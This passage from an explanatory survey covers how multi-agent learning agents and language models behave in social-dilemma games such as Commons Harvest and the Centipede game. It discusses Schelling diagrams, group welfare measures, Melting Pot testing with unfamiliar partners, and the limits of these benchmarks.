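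### When someone else might eat it

The case for restraint so far assumes that the other agents will leave the apple, and this assumption is often its weaker part. If agents don't discount future rewards and 500 steps remain, the cross could still produce more than 40 apples under the original rule, which is over three for each of twelve agents. Sharing that harvest would be much better than taking 1 point now. But an agent that leaves the apple gets nothing if another agent takes it.

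According to Agapiou and colleagues, the tragedy in Commons Harvest arises because an agent in a group has a reason to take the last apple before someone else does. An agent on its own has no reason to take it, except near the end of an episode, when there is too little time for apples to regrow.

Suppose seven agents share a patch and *V* is 14. If everyone leaves the apple, each agent can expect 2 points, compared with 1 for eating it. Leaving it is worthwhile if the chance that all six others do the same is more than one-half. If the six decide independently, each must leave it with a probability of at least 0.89. In the four-move Centipede game, passing is worthwhile for a player who cares only about money if the chance that a single opponent will pass is more than one in seven.

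Agents in the orchard need patience as well as trust, because they are tempted again at every step. In the cross, the first new apple takes about 25 steps to appear under the original rule. If each of the six other agents has only a 1 per cent chance of eating the last apple at each step, the apple has about a 22 per cent chance of surviving for 25 steps.

The assumption of equal shares is a simplification. An agent's expected share depends on how many agents can reach the patch, not how many are in the game. An agent that keeps everyone else away can expect to collect all of *V*, so it has the same reason to protect the patch as a sole owner. Territories and beams can therefore protect apples without making any agent less selfish.

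### Schelling diagrams

If each player has two choices, a payoff table needs four cells for two players but 128 for seven. Researchers use a simpler picture called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. One line shows what an agent would earn by cooperating, and another shows what it would earn by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. Hughes and colleagues write these lines as *R*c(*l* + 1) and *R*d(*l*), where *l* is the number of other agents who cooperate. The cooperating line uses *l* + 1 because the count includes the agent itself.

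The last-apple example is a simple version of the dilemma. The table below covers the case of seven agents, who each decide whether to grab the apple or leave it. If several try to grab it, each of them has an equal chance of getting it.

| Others who leave the apple | Payoff for grabbing | Payoff for leaving if *V* = 4 | Payoff for leaving if *V* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
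| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 2.00 |

When *V* is 4, grabbing yields more in every row, so the agents face a prisoner's dilemma, with both fear and greed as motives. When *V* is 14, leaving the apple yields more if all six others leave it, so greed is no longer a motive. Grabbing still yields more in every other row. This is a seven-player Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which everyone leaves the apple and another in which everyone grabs. The same orchard can therefore be either game, depending on the size of the patch and the time remaining.

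Nobody can work out these lines exactly for a whole episode of the game, so researchers estimate them by running it. They need some agents who cooperate and some who defect, and different groups have produced them in different ways:

- Hughes and colleagues changed the environment so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas. They then trained these agents alongside others who could pick anywhere, and the resulting diagram met their conditions for a social dilemma.
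- Perolat and colleagues compared agents that use the beam with agents that don't. Late in training, using it paid more however many others did so, which makes universal use the equilibrium. But the average return was highest when seven of the twelve agents did not use it.
- Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, gave copies of a language model different written instructions. Some copies were to care about the group's total and others only about their own score. The selfish copies earned more for every number of cooperative partners.

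In all three diagrams, individual interest conflicts with the group's, but "cooperation" means something different in each. An agent could refrain from using the beam and still strip every patch it visits. The diagrams also treat each agent as choosing once between two fixed policies, while a real agent can change its behaviour during an episode and harvest with restraint in one patch but greedily in another.

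### Four ways to measure the outcome

An agent's score alone doesn't measure how well the group is doing. An agent can get better at finding apples yet earn less, because the others have also improved and the orchard runs out sooner. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures for the whole group. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of agents and *T* is the number of steps in an episode. *R*ᵢ is agent *i*'s total reward, *t*ᵢ is the average step at which it collects its apples, and *O*ᵢ is how many steps it spends out of the game after a hit. Researchers average each result over many episodes.

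| Measure | Formula | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | *U* = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ / *T* | The group collects many apples per step |
| Equality | *E* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ \|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ\| / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ) | The agents earn similar amounts |
| Sustainability | *S* = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ / *N* | The agents are still collecting apples late in the episode |
| Peace | *P* = (*NT* − Σᵢ *O*ᵢ) / *T* | Few agents are out of the game |

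Efficiency is the collective return divided by the length of the episode. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/*N* if one of *N* agents earns everything, which is about 0.08 for twelve agents.

Agents that collect apples at an even rate throughout a 1,000-step episode get a Sustainability score of about 500. If they strip the orchard at an even rate and finish by step 500, they score about 250. Some papers, such as *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), divide the score by the episode length, so steady picking gives 0.5. Peace is the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents, it is 12 if nobody is hit, and 10.8 if every agent is hit four times and misses a total of 100 steps.

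Each measure can mislead on its own. Equality is high when all agents collect equally few apples. Sustainability is high when agents ignore most of the apples and collect a few near the end. A group can be peaceful while it strips the orchard, and in trained groups, sustainability can rise while peace falls. Efficiency is closest to what the dilemma is about, but it doesn't measure who gets the apples. A group that shares the harvest can have the same efficiency as one where a few agents keep the others out.

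### How the versions differ

In all the main versions, apples regrow only near other apples. The versions differ in how many agents share the orchard, how clearly it is divided into patches, and what the beam does.

| Version | Agents | Length of play | Orchard | Effect of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original commons game | 12 | 1,000 steps | Open map, with walls in some variants | Removes the target for 25 steps |
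| Harvest | 5 | 1,000 steps | Growth varies with local density | Fines the target |
| HarvestPatch | 5 | 1,000 steps | Separate patches | Fines the target |
| Commons Harvest Open | 7 | 1,000 steps | Six patches | Removes the target for a time |
| Small Harvest | 2 | 100 steps | One small orchard | Removes the target for a time |
| OpenHarvest | 5 | Five trials of up to 400 steps | Six patches in up to five colours | Sends the target away for 12 steps |

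In Harvest, it is hard to say exactly when an agent defects. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* notes that the game has no clear measure of helpful behaviour, although taking an apple with few neighbours is harmful. Defection is easier to judge in HarvestPatch, where every apple is within the regrowth range of all the others in its patch and of none in other patches. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* calls the last apple in a patch "endangered", and a group can harvest indefinitely if nobody eats one. Researchers can count the endangered apples each agent takes. The clearer boundary also gives agents a simpler rule to learn, so success in HarvestPatch may not carry over to Harvest.

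Even the same version of the game can vary between studies. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses HarvestPatch with six agents and a beam that removes its target instead of fining it. Unlike a fine, removal reduces the number of agents picking apples, which somewhat eases the pressure on the orchard.

Commons Harvest Open has four large patches of apples and two small ones, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). Agapiou and colleagues describe two variants that change who can reach the apples. In Commons Harvest Closed, the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend, so much of the group problem becomes separate single-agent problems, which are far easier to solve. In Commons Harvest Partnership, each room has two entrances and takes two agents to defend. Each partner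 must trust the other to guard an entrance and to leave enough apples for both. Neither variant tests whether a whole group can share an open orchard, so a good result in either is weak evidence of how agents will do in Commons Harvest Open.

*Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* uses a two-player version of the game. Each agent bears half of the loss from a dead patch, which weakens the dilemma because eating the last apple is tempting only if *V* is between 1 and 2. The short episodes strengthen the dilemma by making *V* smaller. This version is quick to run, but it is a poor guide to how a large group would behave over a long period.

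In OpenHarvest, the version by Guo and colleagues, agents face the same dilemma but must also discover what the apples are worth. Apples come in five colours and pass through unripe, ripe and over-ripe stages. For each colour, one hidden rule sets how many points an apple is worth at each stage, and another sets how fast the tree recovers after an agent picks an apple at that stage. In one episode, for example, a cyan apple was worth 1 point when unripe, 0.25 when ripe and 0.5 when over-ripe. The stage worth the most points may also be the one that slows regrowth most. There are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sets of rules, and each set stays the same for five trials so that agents can use what they have learned.

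OpenHarvest also makes unpicked apples rot eventually. The tree then produces a new apple after a fixed delay, even if no other apples are nearby. Leaving the last apple alone therefore never kills a patch, while eating it does. The players are language models, and their instructions explain this before the first trial, including that a patch eaten bare will produce nothing more. In the other versions, agents that learn from reward have to discover this by destroying patches and finding that nothing grows back.

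## Why are these games used to test whether learning agents cooperate?

A cooperation score means little without something to compare it with. If seven agents collect 200 apples between them, they may have shown great restraint or ruined the orchard. It depends on what selfish agents would have collected and how much the orchard could have yielded. A useful test therefore needs a known selfish outcome, a known better outcome for the group, and a measure of where a result falls between them. A simple measure is the share of the gap that the agents close:

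(joint payoff − selfish joint payoff) / (best joint payoff − selfish joint payoff).

Researchers can calculate exactly how much two selfish players would earn in the Centipede game and the most that any pair could earn. In the four-move version, these totals are 50 cents and $8. Pairs in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment earned about $2.14 per game on average, which is about 22 per cent of the way from the selfish total to the maximum.

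For a full-sized orchard, researchers have to estimate the same figures by training agents under different rewards. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt several Melting Pot games to run faster. They trained some groups in which each agent received only its own reward and others in which all agents shared a common reward. The table shows the average returns.

| Version | Own reward only | Common reward |
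|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest Open | 67 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest Closed | 71 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest Partnership | 69 | 342 |

The gap is large, but both columns are estimates. The left-hand column shows the result one learning algorithm reached, which may not be an equilibrium. The right-hand column shows what agents achieved with a common reward, and a better method might harvest more. In Cleanup, agents with a common reward averaged 970, while agents that kept part of their own reward and shared the rest averaged 1,780, so the common-reward result was far below the best possible.

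The kind of dilemma the orchard poses is also uncertain. The Schelling diagrams in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* show that an agent in Harvest has a reason to defect. *SocialJax*, by Guo and colleagues, found no greed in Commons Harvest Open, since an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, but it did find fear, since one defector could do the group severe damage. The two papers used different versions of the game. The defectors in *SocialJax* had also learned among other selfish agents, so they may not have known how to exploit a well-stocked orchard. Whether greed is present matters because full cooperation can sustain itself, as in the Stag Hunt, only without it.

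### What each game isolates

Passing in the Centipede game takes no skill, and both players see every move. If a trained agent takes the larger share on its first turn, the cause must be its incentives, its expectations of the other player or the way it learned. This makes the game a fairly clean test of trust over a series of visible moves.

The Apple Picking game tests restraint in agents that must also learn how to harvest. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the Matrix*, a review of experiments on cooperation, that an agent's main difficulty early in training is finding and eating fruit, and that competition becomes the main difficulty only once the other agents can do this too. The agents therefore create the dilemma by learning to harvest, and a test that ends too early may miss it.

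The orchard also lets agents cooperate in ways that its designers never listed as moves, such as dividing the land or taking turns. Hertz and colleagues point out that the rules in long-lasting fisheries mostly cover where, when and how people may fish, rather than how much they may catch. The Centipede game's two moves, Take and Pass, cannot represent such rules. The review uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where people can plan for every possibility in advance, and large worlds, where they have to leave some decisions until later. The Centipede game is a small world, and the orchard is closer to a large one.

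### Why researchers start with a small game

Each player in a six-move Centipede game has eight complete plans, so there are 64 possible pairs of plans. A researcher can work out the result of every pair and compare what an agent learned with the best reply to its partner. If the agent's estimate of the value of passing is wrong, the researcher can find the move where the error begins. A poor harvest in the Apple Picking game is much harder to diagnose, because it could come from selfishness, weak exploration, bad navigation or a programming mistake.

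*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) presents twenty games with equilibria that researchers can calculate. It similarly argues that these solutions give claims about cooperation a reference point, which comparing algorithms with one another does not provide. In such a comparison, one algorithm can beat another even though both do badly.

Small games also remove much of the noise. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent remembers only the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating fully describe such an agent's behavior, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Its expected return can then be calculated with a formula instead of estimated from thousands of games.

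Training time is another reason. According to Guo and colleagues, a billion steps of training in Coins, a simple two-player game in Melting Pot, took about 1,300 hours with one standard software library and 150 with another. Their own version took less than three hours, but a researcher may still need many runs to find good settings. The small two-player Harvest in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* is a compromise, chosen because experiments run faster and the results are easier to interpret.

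A method that fails in the Centipede game could still work in the Apple Picking game, where agents can defend territory or use a beam against those that overharvest. The smaller Centipede game is therefore better for finding out why a method works or fails than for ruling methods out.

### How the scores mislead

Researchers usually score the Centipede game by the move at which it stops or by the players' joint payoff, and the two measures can give quite different results for the same games. If we number the endings of the four-move version from 1 to 5, McKelvey and Palfrey's participants stopped at 2.75 on average, 44 per cent of the way from the first ending to the last. Their joint payoff was only 22 per cent of the way from the payoff at the first ending to the payoff at the last, because the pot doubles with each Pass and so most of the money is added at the end.

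Random play also raises the score. Two players who flip a coin at every move have no tendency to cooperate, but they would average $1.50 between them and close 13 per cent of the gap. Researchers should therefore report a score alongside the results for both random and selfish agents.

Some researchers instead measure how closely agents match people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* compares the probability that a language model takes at each move with the rate among human participants. The researchers gave eight models descriptions of the participants' social preferences to act on. In a version where both players get nothing if nobody takes, flipping a coin still matched the human pattern more closely than six of the eight models did. In another version, where the players split the pot equally if nobody takes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the closest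 match. Yet this model had a success rate below 23 per cent on a test of whether it understood the game, which suggests that a close match to human choices is weak evidence that a model made them for human reasons.

An agent that always passes gets the highest possible joint score when paired with a copy of itself. But its own payoff depends heavily on the other player, as the table shows for Ann, the first player in the four-move game.

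| Ann's plan | Bob takes at move 2 | Bob takes at move 4 | Bob always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Pass, then take at move 3 | $0.20 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Always pass | $0.20 | $0.80 | $6.40 |

If Bob plans to take at move 4, Ann gets half as much by always passing as she would by taking at move 3. At move 3, she can't tell whether he plans to take or always pass, because he passes at move 2 either way. A test that pairs her only with a generous partner will not show whether she can protect herself. This matters in practice because GPT-5.1, one of the eight language models, passed at every move in the version with an equal final split.

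In the Apple Picking game, researchers mainly measure collective return and the number of apples left on the trees, and some also measure equality, sustainability and peace. The number of apples left is misleading when agents are bad at picking them, because an agent that keeps walking into walls also leaves plenty of fruit and so appears restrained.

Agents can also leave too many apples on purpose. Guo and colleagues trained some agents with a penalty for earning too much relative to the others. In Commons Harvest Open, these agents left about 38 apples standing, compared with 24 for agents with a common reward, but their return was only about 255, compared with 420. They seem more cooperative if judged by the number of apples left, but they wasted much of what the orchard could produce.

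Researchers can distinguish restraint from poor picking skill by checking whether the same agents harvest quickly when apples are plentiful. A more direct check is to count the last apples that agents leave unpicked in HarvestPatch, though an unpicked apple is evidence of restraint only if an agent could easily have reached it.

### Testing agents with strangers

Agents trained together can become so used to one another that their scores are a poor guide to how they would treat other agents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for this in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Researchers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like, then place them in the same game with unfamiliar agents, called the background population. The trained agents can react to what the unfamiliar agents do, but their policies no longer change.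 The main score is the average return of the trained agents alone.

The protocol has three kinds of test:

- In resident mode, the trained agents are in the majority and a few strangers join them.
- In visitor mode, the strangers are in the majority, so the trained agents may have to fit in with their customs.
- In universalization mode, copies of a single trained agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

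Agapiou and colleagues describe two resident tests for Commons Harvest Open. In each, five trained agents share the orchard with two strangers who overharvest. The strangers are quick to use the beam in one test but never use it in the other, because they lost reward for firing during their own training. To succeed, the five agents have to harvest with restraint and drive the strangers away from the patches. Agents that have only learned to leave apples for one another may never have needed to defend them.

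A visitor test in Commons Harvest Partnership places one trained agent among six agents it has never met, which guard their entrances and harvest sustainably. The trained agent does well if it guards the other entrance and leaves enough apples unpicked. This tests whether it can cooperate with an unfamiliar partner, which a high training score cannot show.

In the 2021 Melting Pot experiments, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained on a shared reward sometimes did as well as selfish agents during training but much worse with unfamiliar partners. This happened in a spatial version of the Stag Hunt, and they explained that the agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. An agent that always passes in the Centipede game has the same weakness. Melting Pot's designers left out turn-based games such as the Centipede game, but researchers could easily test a Centipede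 agent with unfamiliar partners in the same way.

Researchers often rescale Melting Pot scores so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1, which hides how good the best one was. In Coins, random agents did so badly that every trained agent looked successful, although Agapiou and colleagues found that none had learned to cooperate. Like efficiency, the average return doesn't measure how the agents divide the apples, so researchers can report equality and the strangers' returns alongside it.

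### How much can such tests show?

The most obvious objection is that these games are too simple. The orchard has only apples and a beam, without the laws, families, debts and history of a real fishery. Hertz and colleagues acknowledge that the agents also differ from people in several ways. The agents usually start with random behaviour and learn slowly, while people bring a lifetime of experience and can work out a new situation quickly. People also cooperate much more in shared-resource experiments when they can talk, even if nobody can enforce a promise. According to the review, no model based on learning agents yet explains why. A game without conversation therefore leaves out one of the main ways people solve the problem.

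Another objection is that results can depend on technical details that have nothing to do with cooperation. Between the two versions of Melting Pot, the simplest of the three main learning algorithms moved from last place to first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a component they had added to rescale rewards during training. Agents trained on a shared reward also did best in the newer Stag Hunt tests, although they had looked exploitable in the earlier ones. The researchers had changed both the agents and the tests, so it is hard to say which change mattered. They warn readers not to treat the scores as a final ranking.

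This objection also applies to the Centipede game, although it has fewer settings to adjust. Two studies of chess players produced opposite results with almost the same rules. If expectations can change human play that much, the move at which an agent stops in one experiment is weak evidence of how it would treat a customer or a colleague.

Defenders reply that the experiments are informative because they are simple. Researchers can change one feature of an orchard, run it again with the same agents and see what happens, which is rarely possible in a fishery. Agapiou and colleagues agree that people will still need to measure the effects of AI systems in the real world, but argue that simulated societies let developers consider social consequences before anyone deploys a system.

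Hertz and colleagues also describe a 2021 study of the game Cleanup, in which McKee and colleagues checked a result from learning agents against human behaviour. When players could see how much cleaning each of the others had done, groups of people and groups of agents both did better, and both did so by taking turns more. The study shows that a simulation can produce a prediction about people that holds when tested. It does not show that reputation would help purely selfish learners, because the agents had a built-in dislike of departing from the group's level of cleaning. The evidence is also limited to one game and one kind of information, in a laboratory rather than a working institution.

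## What do learning agents do in the Centipede game?

Some learning agents pass to the end of the Centipede game and others take at the first move. Even pairs of agents trained in the same way can differ this much. The result depends largely on how the agents explore and what they compare when judging which choice is better.

### How taking spreads from the last move

Suppose Ann and Bob are independent learners in the four-move game, and both start by taking or passing with equal probability at every move. Ann gets $0.40 by taking at move 1, but she averages $0.90 if she passes and then takes at move 3, and $1.90 if she always passes. Early in training, she should therefore become more likely to pass, and so should Bob at move 2.

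The incentive to take begins at move 4, where Bob gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing. At each of the first three moves, passing is better unless the other player takes at the next move with a probability above 6/7. Once Bob takes at move 4 more often than that, Ann does better by taking at move 3. Once she takes there more than six times in seven, Bob does better by taking at move 2. Once he takes that often too, Ann does better by taking at move 1. When she learns to do so, the agents have reached the backward-induction outcome without reasoning about each other.

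Exploration delays this process. Suppose an agent has learned to take but still acts at random with probability *ε*. Half of its random actions are passes, so it takes with probability 1 − *ε*/2. This is above 6/7 only when *ε* is below 2/7, or about 0.29. While both agents explore more than this, passing remains the better choice at the first three moves. Perolat and colleagues lowered *ε* from 1 to 0.1 in their orchard. On the same schedule in the Centipede game, taking could not start to spread until *ε* had fallen below 0.29.

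The agents also need to reach the end of the game to learn about it. When both flip coins, they reach move *k* with probability

(1/2)^(*k* − 1).

They reach move 4 in one game out of eight and the full $8 in one out of sixteen. In a 20-move game, they would reach the last move about once in 524,000 games. Because they so rarely reach the late moves, it is hard for them to discover how much they could earn by passing, which slows down cooperation. It is also hard for Bob to learn that he should take at the end, which slows down the collapse of cooperation.

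Once the agents have learned to take, they reach the late moves even less often. If each of them passes only 5 per cent of the time, they reach move 4 once in 8,000 games. If Bob then became willing to pass again, Ann would find out only in the one game out of twenty where she passed at move 1, and she would need several such games to change her estimate, so early taking is slow to reverse.

### Rules that lead to early taking

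Several economists have proved that simple learning rules lead to the backward-induction outcome under certain conditions. In 2005, Jean-François Laslier and Bernard Walliser studied players who choose each move with a probability proportional to the total payoff it has earned them so far. They showed that play converges with probability 1 to the subgame-perfect equilibrium in finite games where players can see all earlier moves and there is only one such equilibrium. The payoffs must be positive because the players turn their totals into probabilities. The four-move Centipede game meets these conditions.

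But convergence can be very slow. At move 4, Take earns Bob twice as much as Pass. Under this rule, his probability of passing there eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. Cutting it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes about a hundred times as many visits, and the players rarely reach that move.

Philippe Jehiel and Dov Samet studied a different rule in the same year. For each move, a player records the average payoff from the games in which they made it. They usually choose the move with the highest average, but occasionally choose at random. If all players follow this rule, they eventually play close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Such players resemble Q-learning agents that never stop exploring, although Q-learning updates its estimates differently.

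### Testing whole plans

*Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) presents a learning process that leads to cooperation instead. Two large populations, one of first players and one of second players, meet at random to play the game. From time to time, an agent tries each possible plan once, each time against a new opponent, and switches to the plan that earned the most. If plans tie, it chooses the one that takes earliest, so the tie-breaking rule does not favour cooperation.

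When agents test each plan only once, their choices depend on the ranking of the payoffs, not their size. The four-move example has the same payoff ranking as the game that Sandholm and colleagues analysed, so their result applies to both. The populations settle into the following mix.

| First player's plan | Share | Second player's plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at move 1 | 11% | Take at move 2 | 34% |
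| Take at move 3 | 50% | Take at move 4 | 42% |
| Always pass | 38% | Always pass | 24% |

These shares imply that about 11 per cent of games end at move 1, 30 per cent at move 2, 33 per cent at move 3 and 16 per cent at move 4, while nobody takes in the remaining 9 per cent. This is fairly close to how McKelvey and Palfrey's participants played (7, 36, 37, 15 and 5 per cent). The similarity does not show that people learn this way, since other models also fit those data reasonably well.

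Individual agents keep switching plans in this mix, but the share of agents using each plan stays the same. Sandholm and colleagues proved that the populations return to it after small disturbances in games of three to six moves. Their numerical results suggest that a similar mix exists in games of up to 20 moves, and that the populations reach it from any starting point except the one where everyone takes immediately. In longer games, nearly all agents pass until the last few moves.

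If everyone takes immediately, no agent sees passing earn more, so nothing changes. But this state is unstable in any game of three or more moves. In the four-move game, suppose that 1 per cent of agents plan to take at their second turn, another 1 per cent plan always to pass, and the rest take at their first turn. A second player who tests "always pass" has a 2 per cent chance of meeting a first player who passes at move 1. If that happens, "always pass" will probably earn more than the other plans, because the agent will probably test those against opponents who take at once. About 2 per cent of the second players who reconsider therefore choose always to pass, compared with 1 per cent before. As these agents become more common, passing earns more, and more agents adopt it.

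#### The effect of more testing

Testing each plan more often makes the agents less cooperative, but only gradually. The results of repeated testing depend on the size of the payoffs. In the game that Sandholm and colleagues analysed, each Pass lowers the passer's payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3. When agents test each plan 32 times in the four-move version, 79 per cent of first players still pass at move 1, and about 7 per cent of second players always pass.

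Some agents still pass at move 4 because the plans are tested against different opponents, and 32 tests are not enough to remove the effect of luck. "Always pass" never earns more than "take at move 4" against the same opponent, yet it comes out ahead in about 28 per cent of comparisons between the two.

With still more tests, the populations can start to cycle. At 200 tests per plan, the share of first players who pass at move 1 rises and falls between 16 and 45 per cent. If the agents knew exactly how the other population was playing and always chose the best reply, they would approach a Nash equilibrium, in which every first player takes immediately.

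#### Why the results differ

The two kinds of learner differ in whether they compare single moves or whole plans. A Bob who learns move by move finds that Take at move 4 always pays $3.20 and Pass always pays $1.60. Nothing else affects the comparison, because Ann has already passed twice. A Bob who tests whole plans might try "always pass" against an Ann who also always passes, and earn $1.60. He might then try "take at move 4" against an Ann who takes at move 3, and earn $0.40. He would then have earned four times as much from "always pass", even though it is the worse plan.

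The amount of experience also matters. Players who follow the rules of Laslier and Walliser or Jehiel and Samet keep adding to their records forever, so good and bad luck eventually average out. But the agents of Sandholm and colleagues start their tests over each time they reconsider, so luck keeps affecting their choices.

Q-learning agents compare moves at the same point in the game and can combine evidence from many games. We might therefore expect them to shift towards taking early if they train for long enough and keep exploring. But the theorems that support this expectation do not cover agents that use neural networks, because changing a network's estimate at one move can also change its estimates at others.

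### Agents that reason by analogy

An agent may also pass because it treats all of its opponent's turns as alike and assumes that the opponent is equally likely to take at each one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studied agents who make this assumption and estimate the probability from experience. Jehiel proposed this kind of reasoning by analogy in 2005.

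Suppose the second player in a ten-move game takes only at move 10. In each game, the first player sees four passes and one Take, and estimates a one-in-five chance of a Take at each of the second player's turns. Passing therefore looks worthwhile even at move 9, although the second player is certain to take next.

He and Libgober mixed these analogy reasoners with rational agents, who predict each move correctly. In their game, each Pass adds *g* to the total payoff, but a player who passes loses a larger amount, *ℓ*, if the other takes next. The agents can tell which kind of opponent they face. When two rational agents meet, the first mover takes immediately and both earn nothing. When a rational agent meets an analogy reasoner, both pass until near the end. The rational agent then takes just before the analogy reasoner would have, or at the last move if it moves second.

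The rational agents therefore exploit the analogy reasoners but do badly against each other, and neither group drives out the other. If the groups grow or shrink according to their payoffs, the stable share of analogy reasoners in a game of *K* moves is

1 − *ℓ* / (*g*(*K* − 2)).

For example, if *g* is 1 and *ℓ* is 1.5, analogy reasoners make up about 63 per cent of the population in a six-move game and 81 per cent in a ten-move game. The result requires at least four moves and *g* greater than 2*ℓ*/(*K* − 2), so they always make up more than half.

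The result also depends on the payoffs. In the dollar game, a version where the player who takes gets the whole pot and the other gets nothing, rational agents earn more than analogy reasoners whatever the proportion of each, so we would expect the analogy reasoners to disappear. He and Libgober also focus on the equilibrium with the most passing. In other equilibria, analogy reasoners take immediately, so they learn nothing about what would have happened next and never change their beliefs.

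This model compares fixed ways of thinking and does not describe how a program learns from scratch. But a neural network could make a similar mistake. Networks tend to give similar estimates for similar inputs, so an agent that has learned that passing is safe at move 20 may also overestimate the value of passing near the end.

### A 50-step game with deep reinforcement learning

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) trained pairs of neural-network agents on a much longer Centipede game. The pot starts at 1 point and grows by 2 with each Pass. A player who takes gets half of the pot plus 1 point, and the other gets half minus 1. If neither player takes within 50 steps, they split the pot equally. The program chooses at random which agent moves first in each game.

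Chatterji and Acar trained independent learners with two standard methods, a deep Q-network (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A DQN is a neural network that learns the values in Q-learning. PPO directly adjusts the probability of each action, making actions that did better than expected more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in each update.

The DQN agents explored in one of two ways. Under the *ε*-greedy rule, they acted at random with a probability that started near 1 and could fall to 0.01. Under the softmax rule, they chose actions with higher estimated values more often but gave every action some chance. The PPO agents needed no separate exploration rule because they already sampled actions from their policies' probabilities.

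The table shows each agent's average return over the last 50 of 500 training games and in separate evaluation games, with standard deviations. Chatterji and Acar repeated the training five times for each method. The last column shows the average probability of passing at a step.

| Agents | Return in training | Return in evaluation | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.4 ± 36.6 | 42.8 ± 35.8 | 0.83 |
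| DQN, *ε*-greedy | 34.6 ± 46.6 | 34.7 ± 46.5 | 0.68 |
| DQN, softmax | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 30.1 ± 38.6 | 0.73 |
| Each of these with a constraint against taking | 100.5 ± 0 | 100.5 ± 0 | 1.00 |

Without the constraint, returns vary widely between games, and for the *ε*-greedy agents the standard deviation is larger than the mean. We would get almost the same mean and standard deviation if about a third of the games ran to the end and the rest stopped immediately. The PPO agents' returns vary less, which suggests that more of their games ended partway through.

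Chatterji and Acar write that the softmax agents did slightly better than the *ε*-greedy ones, but the softmax agents had lower average returns, especially in training. Two players who flip coins would average 1.5 points each in this game, so a training return of 1.7 is hardly better than random play. One possible reason is that a single exploratory Take ends the game. If two agents each pass with 95 per cent probability on each turn, they get through 100 turns in only about 0.6 per cent of games. So agents that had learned to favour passing could still have ended games early while exploring.

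#### Why random agents advance only a quarter of the time

In the usual Centipede game, a coin-flipping player passes half the time. Chatterji and Acar report a figure of 25 per cent because they merged each pair of turns into one stage, where both agents choose at the same time and the game continues only if both pass (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). Coin-flipping agents therefore reach stage *n* with probability 0.25^(*n* − 1), or stage 5 in one game out of 256. Exploration is no harder than in a turn-based game, since each stage contains two decisions.

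Chatterji and Acar explain early taking by these low probabilities: the agents rarely see the later stages, while taking early gives a small but reliable reward. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation. A player who passes in this game loses 1 point if the other takes next. If the other passes, the player can gain 2 points by taking on their next turn. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the other player takes less than two-thirds of the time. A partner who chooses at random takes only half the time, so accurate estimates would favour passing from the start. The agents may have formed poor estimates from a few unlucky games, or one of them may have learned to take before the other had learned to pass.

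Another problem is that the last player had no reason to take if the program followed the published rules. To get 100.5 points each, two agents need to split a pot of 201, which takes 100 passes from the starting pot of 1 point, two in each of the 50 stages. Under the published rules, the pot on the last turn is 199, and taking gives the last player 100.5 points, the same as passing.

This removes the usual reason to take early, which is that the last player will take, so each earlier player does better by taking first. Passing throughout becomes an equilibrium and taking immediately remains one, so the game is more like a Stag Hunt than a standard Centipede game. Having two equilibria could explain why some pairs passed to the end while others stopped early. It also means the experiment is weak evidence that agents can learn to cooperate when the last player gains by taking.

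#### What the constraint does

The agents with a constraint used what Chatterji and Acar call a shield, a logical rule that changes the agent's policy before it acts. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by the chance that the action satisfies the rule, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of an action = old probability × chance that it satisfies the rule / total chance that the agent's choice satisfies the rule.

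In the Centipede game, the rule classes every Take as unsafe, so the agent takes with probability 0 and passes with probability 1, whatever it has learned. The agents played to the end from the first training game and always earned 100.5 points. These scores show that the shield works as a restriction, but not that the agents learned to value passing or would keep passing without the shield.

### Language models in two six-move games

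Language models can play the Centipede game without learning it by trial and error. In October 2026, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* reported results for eight models. OpenAI made four of them: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, called Mini and Nano. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemma 4 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

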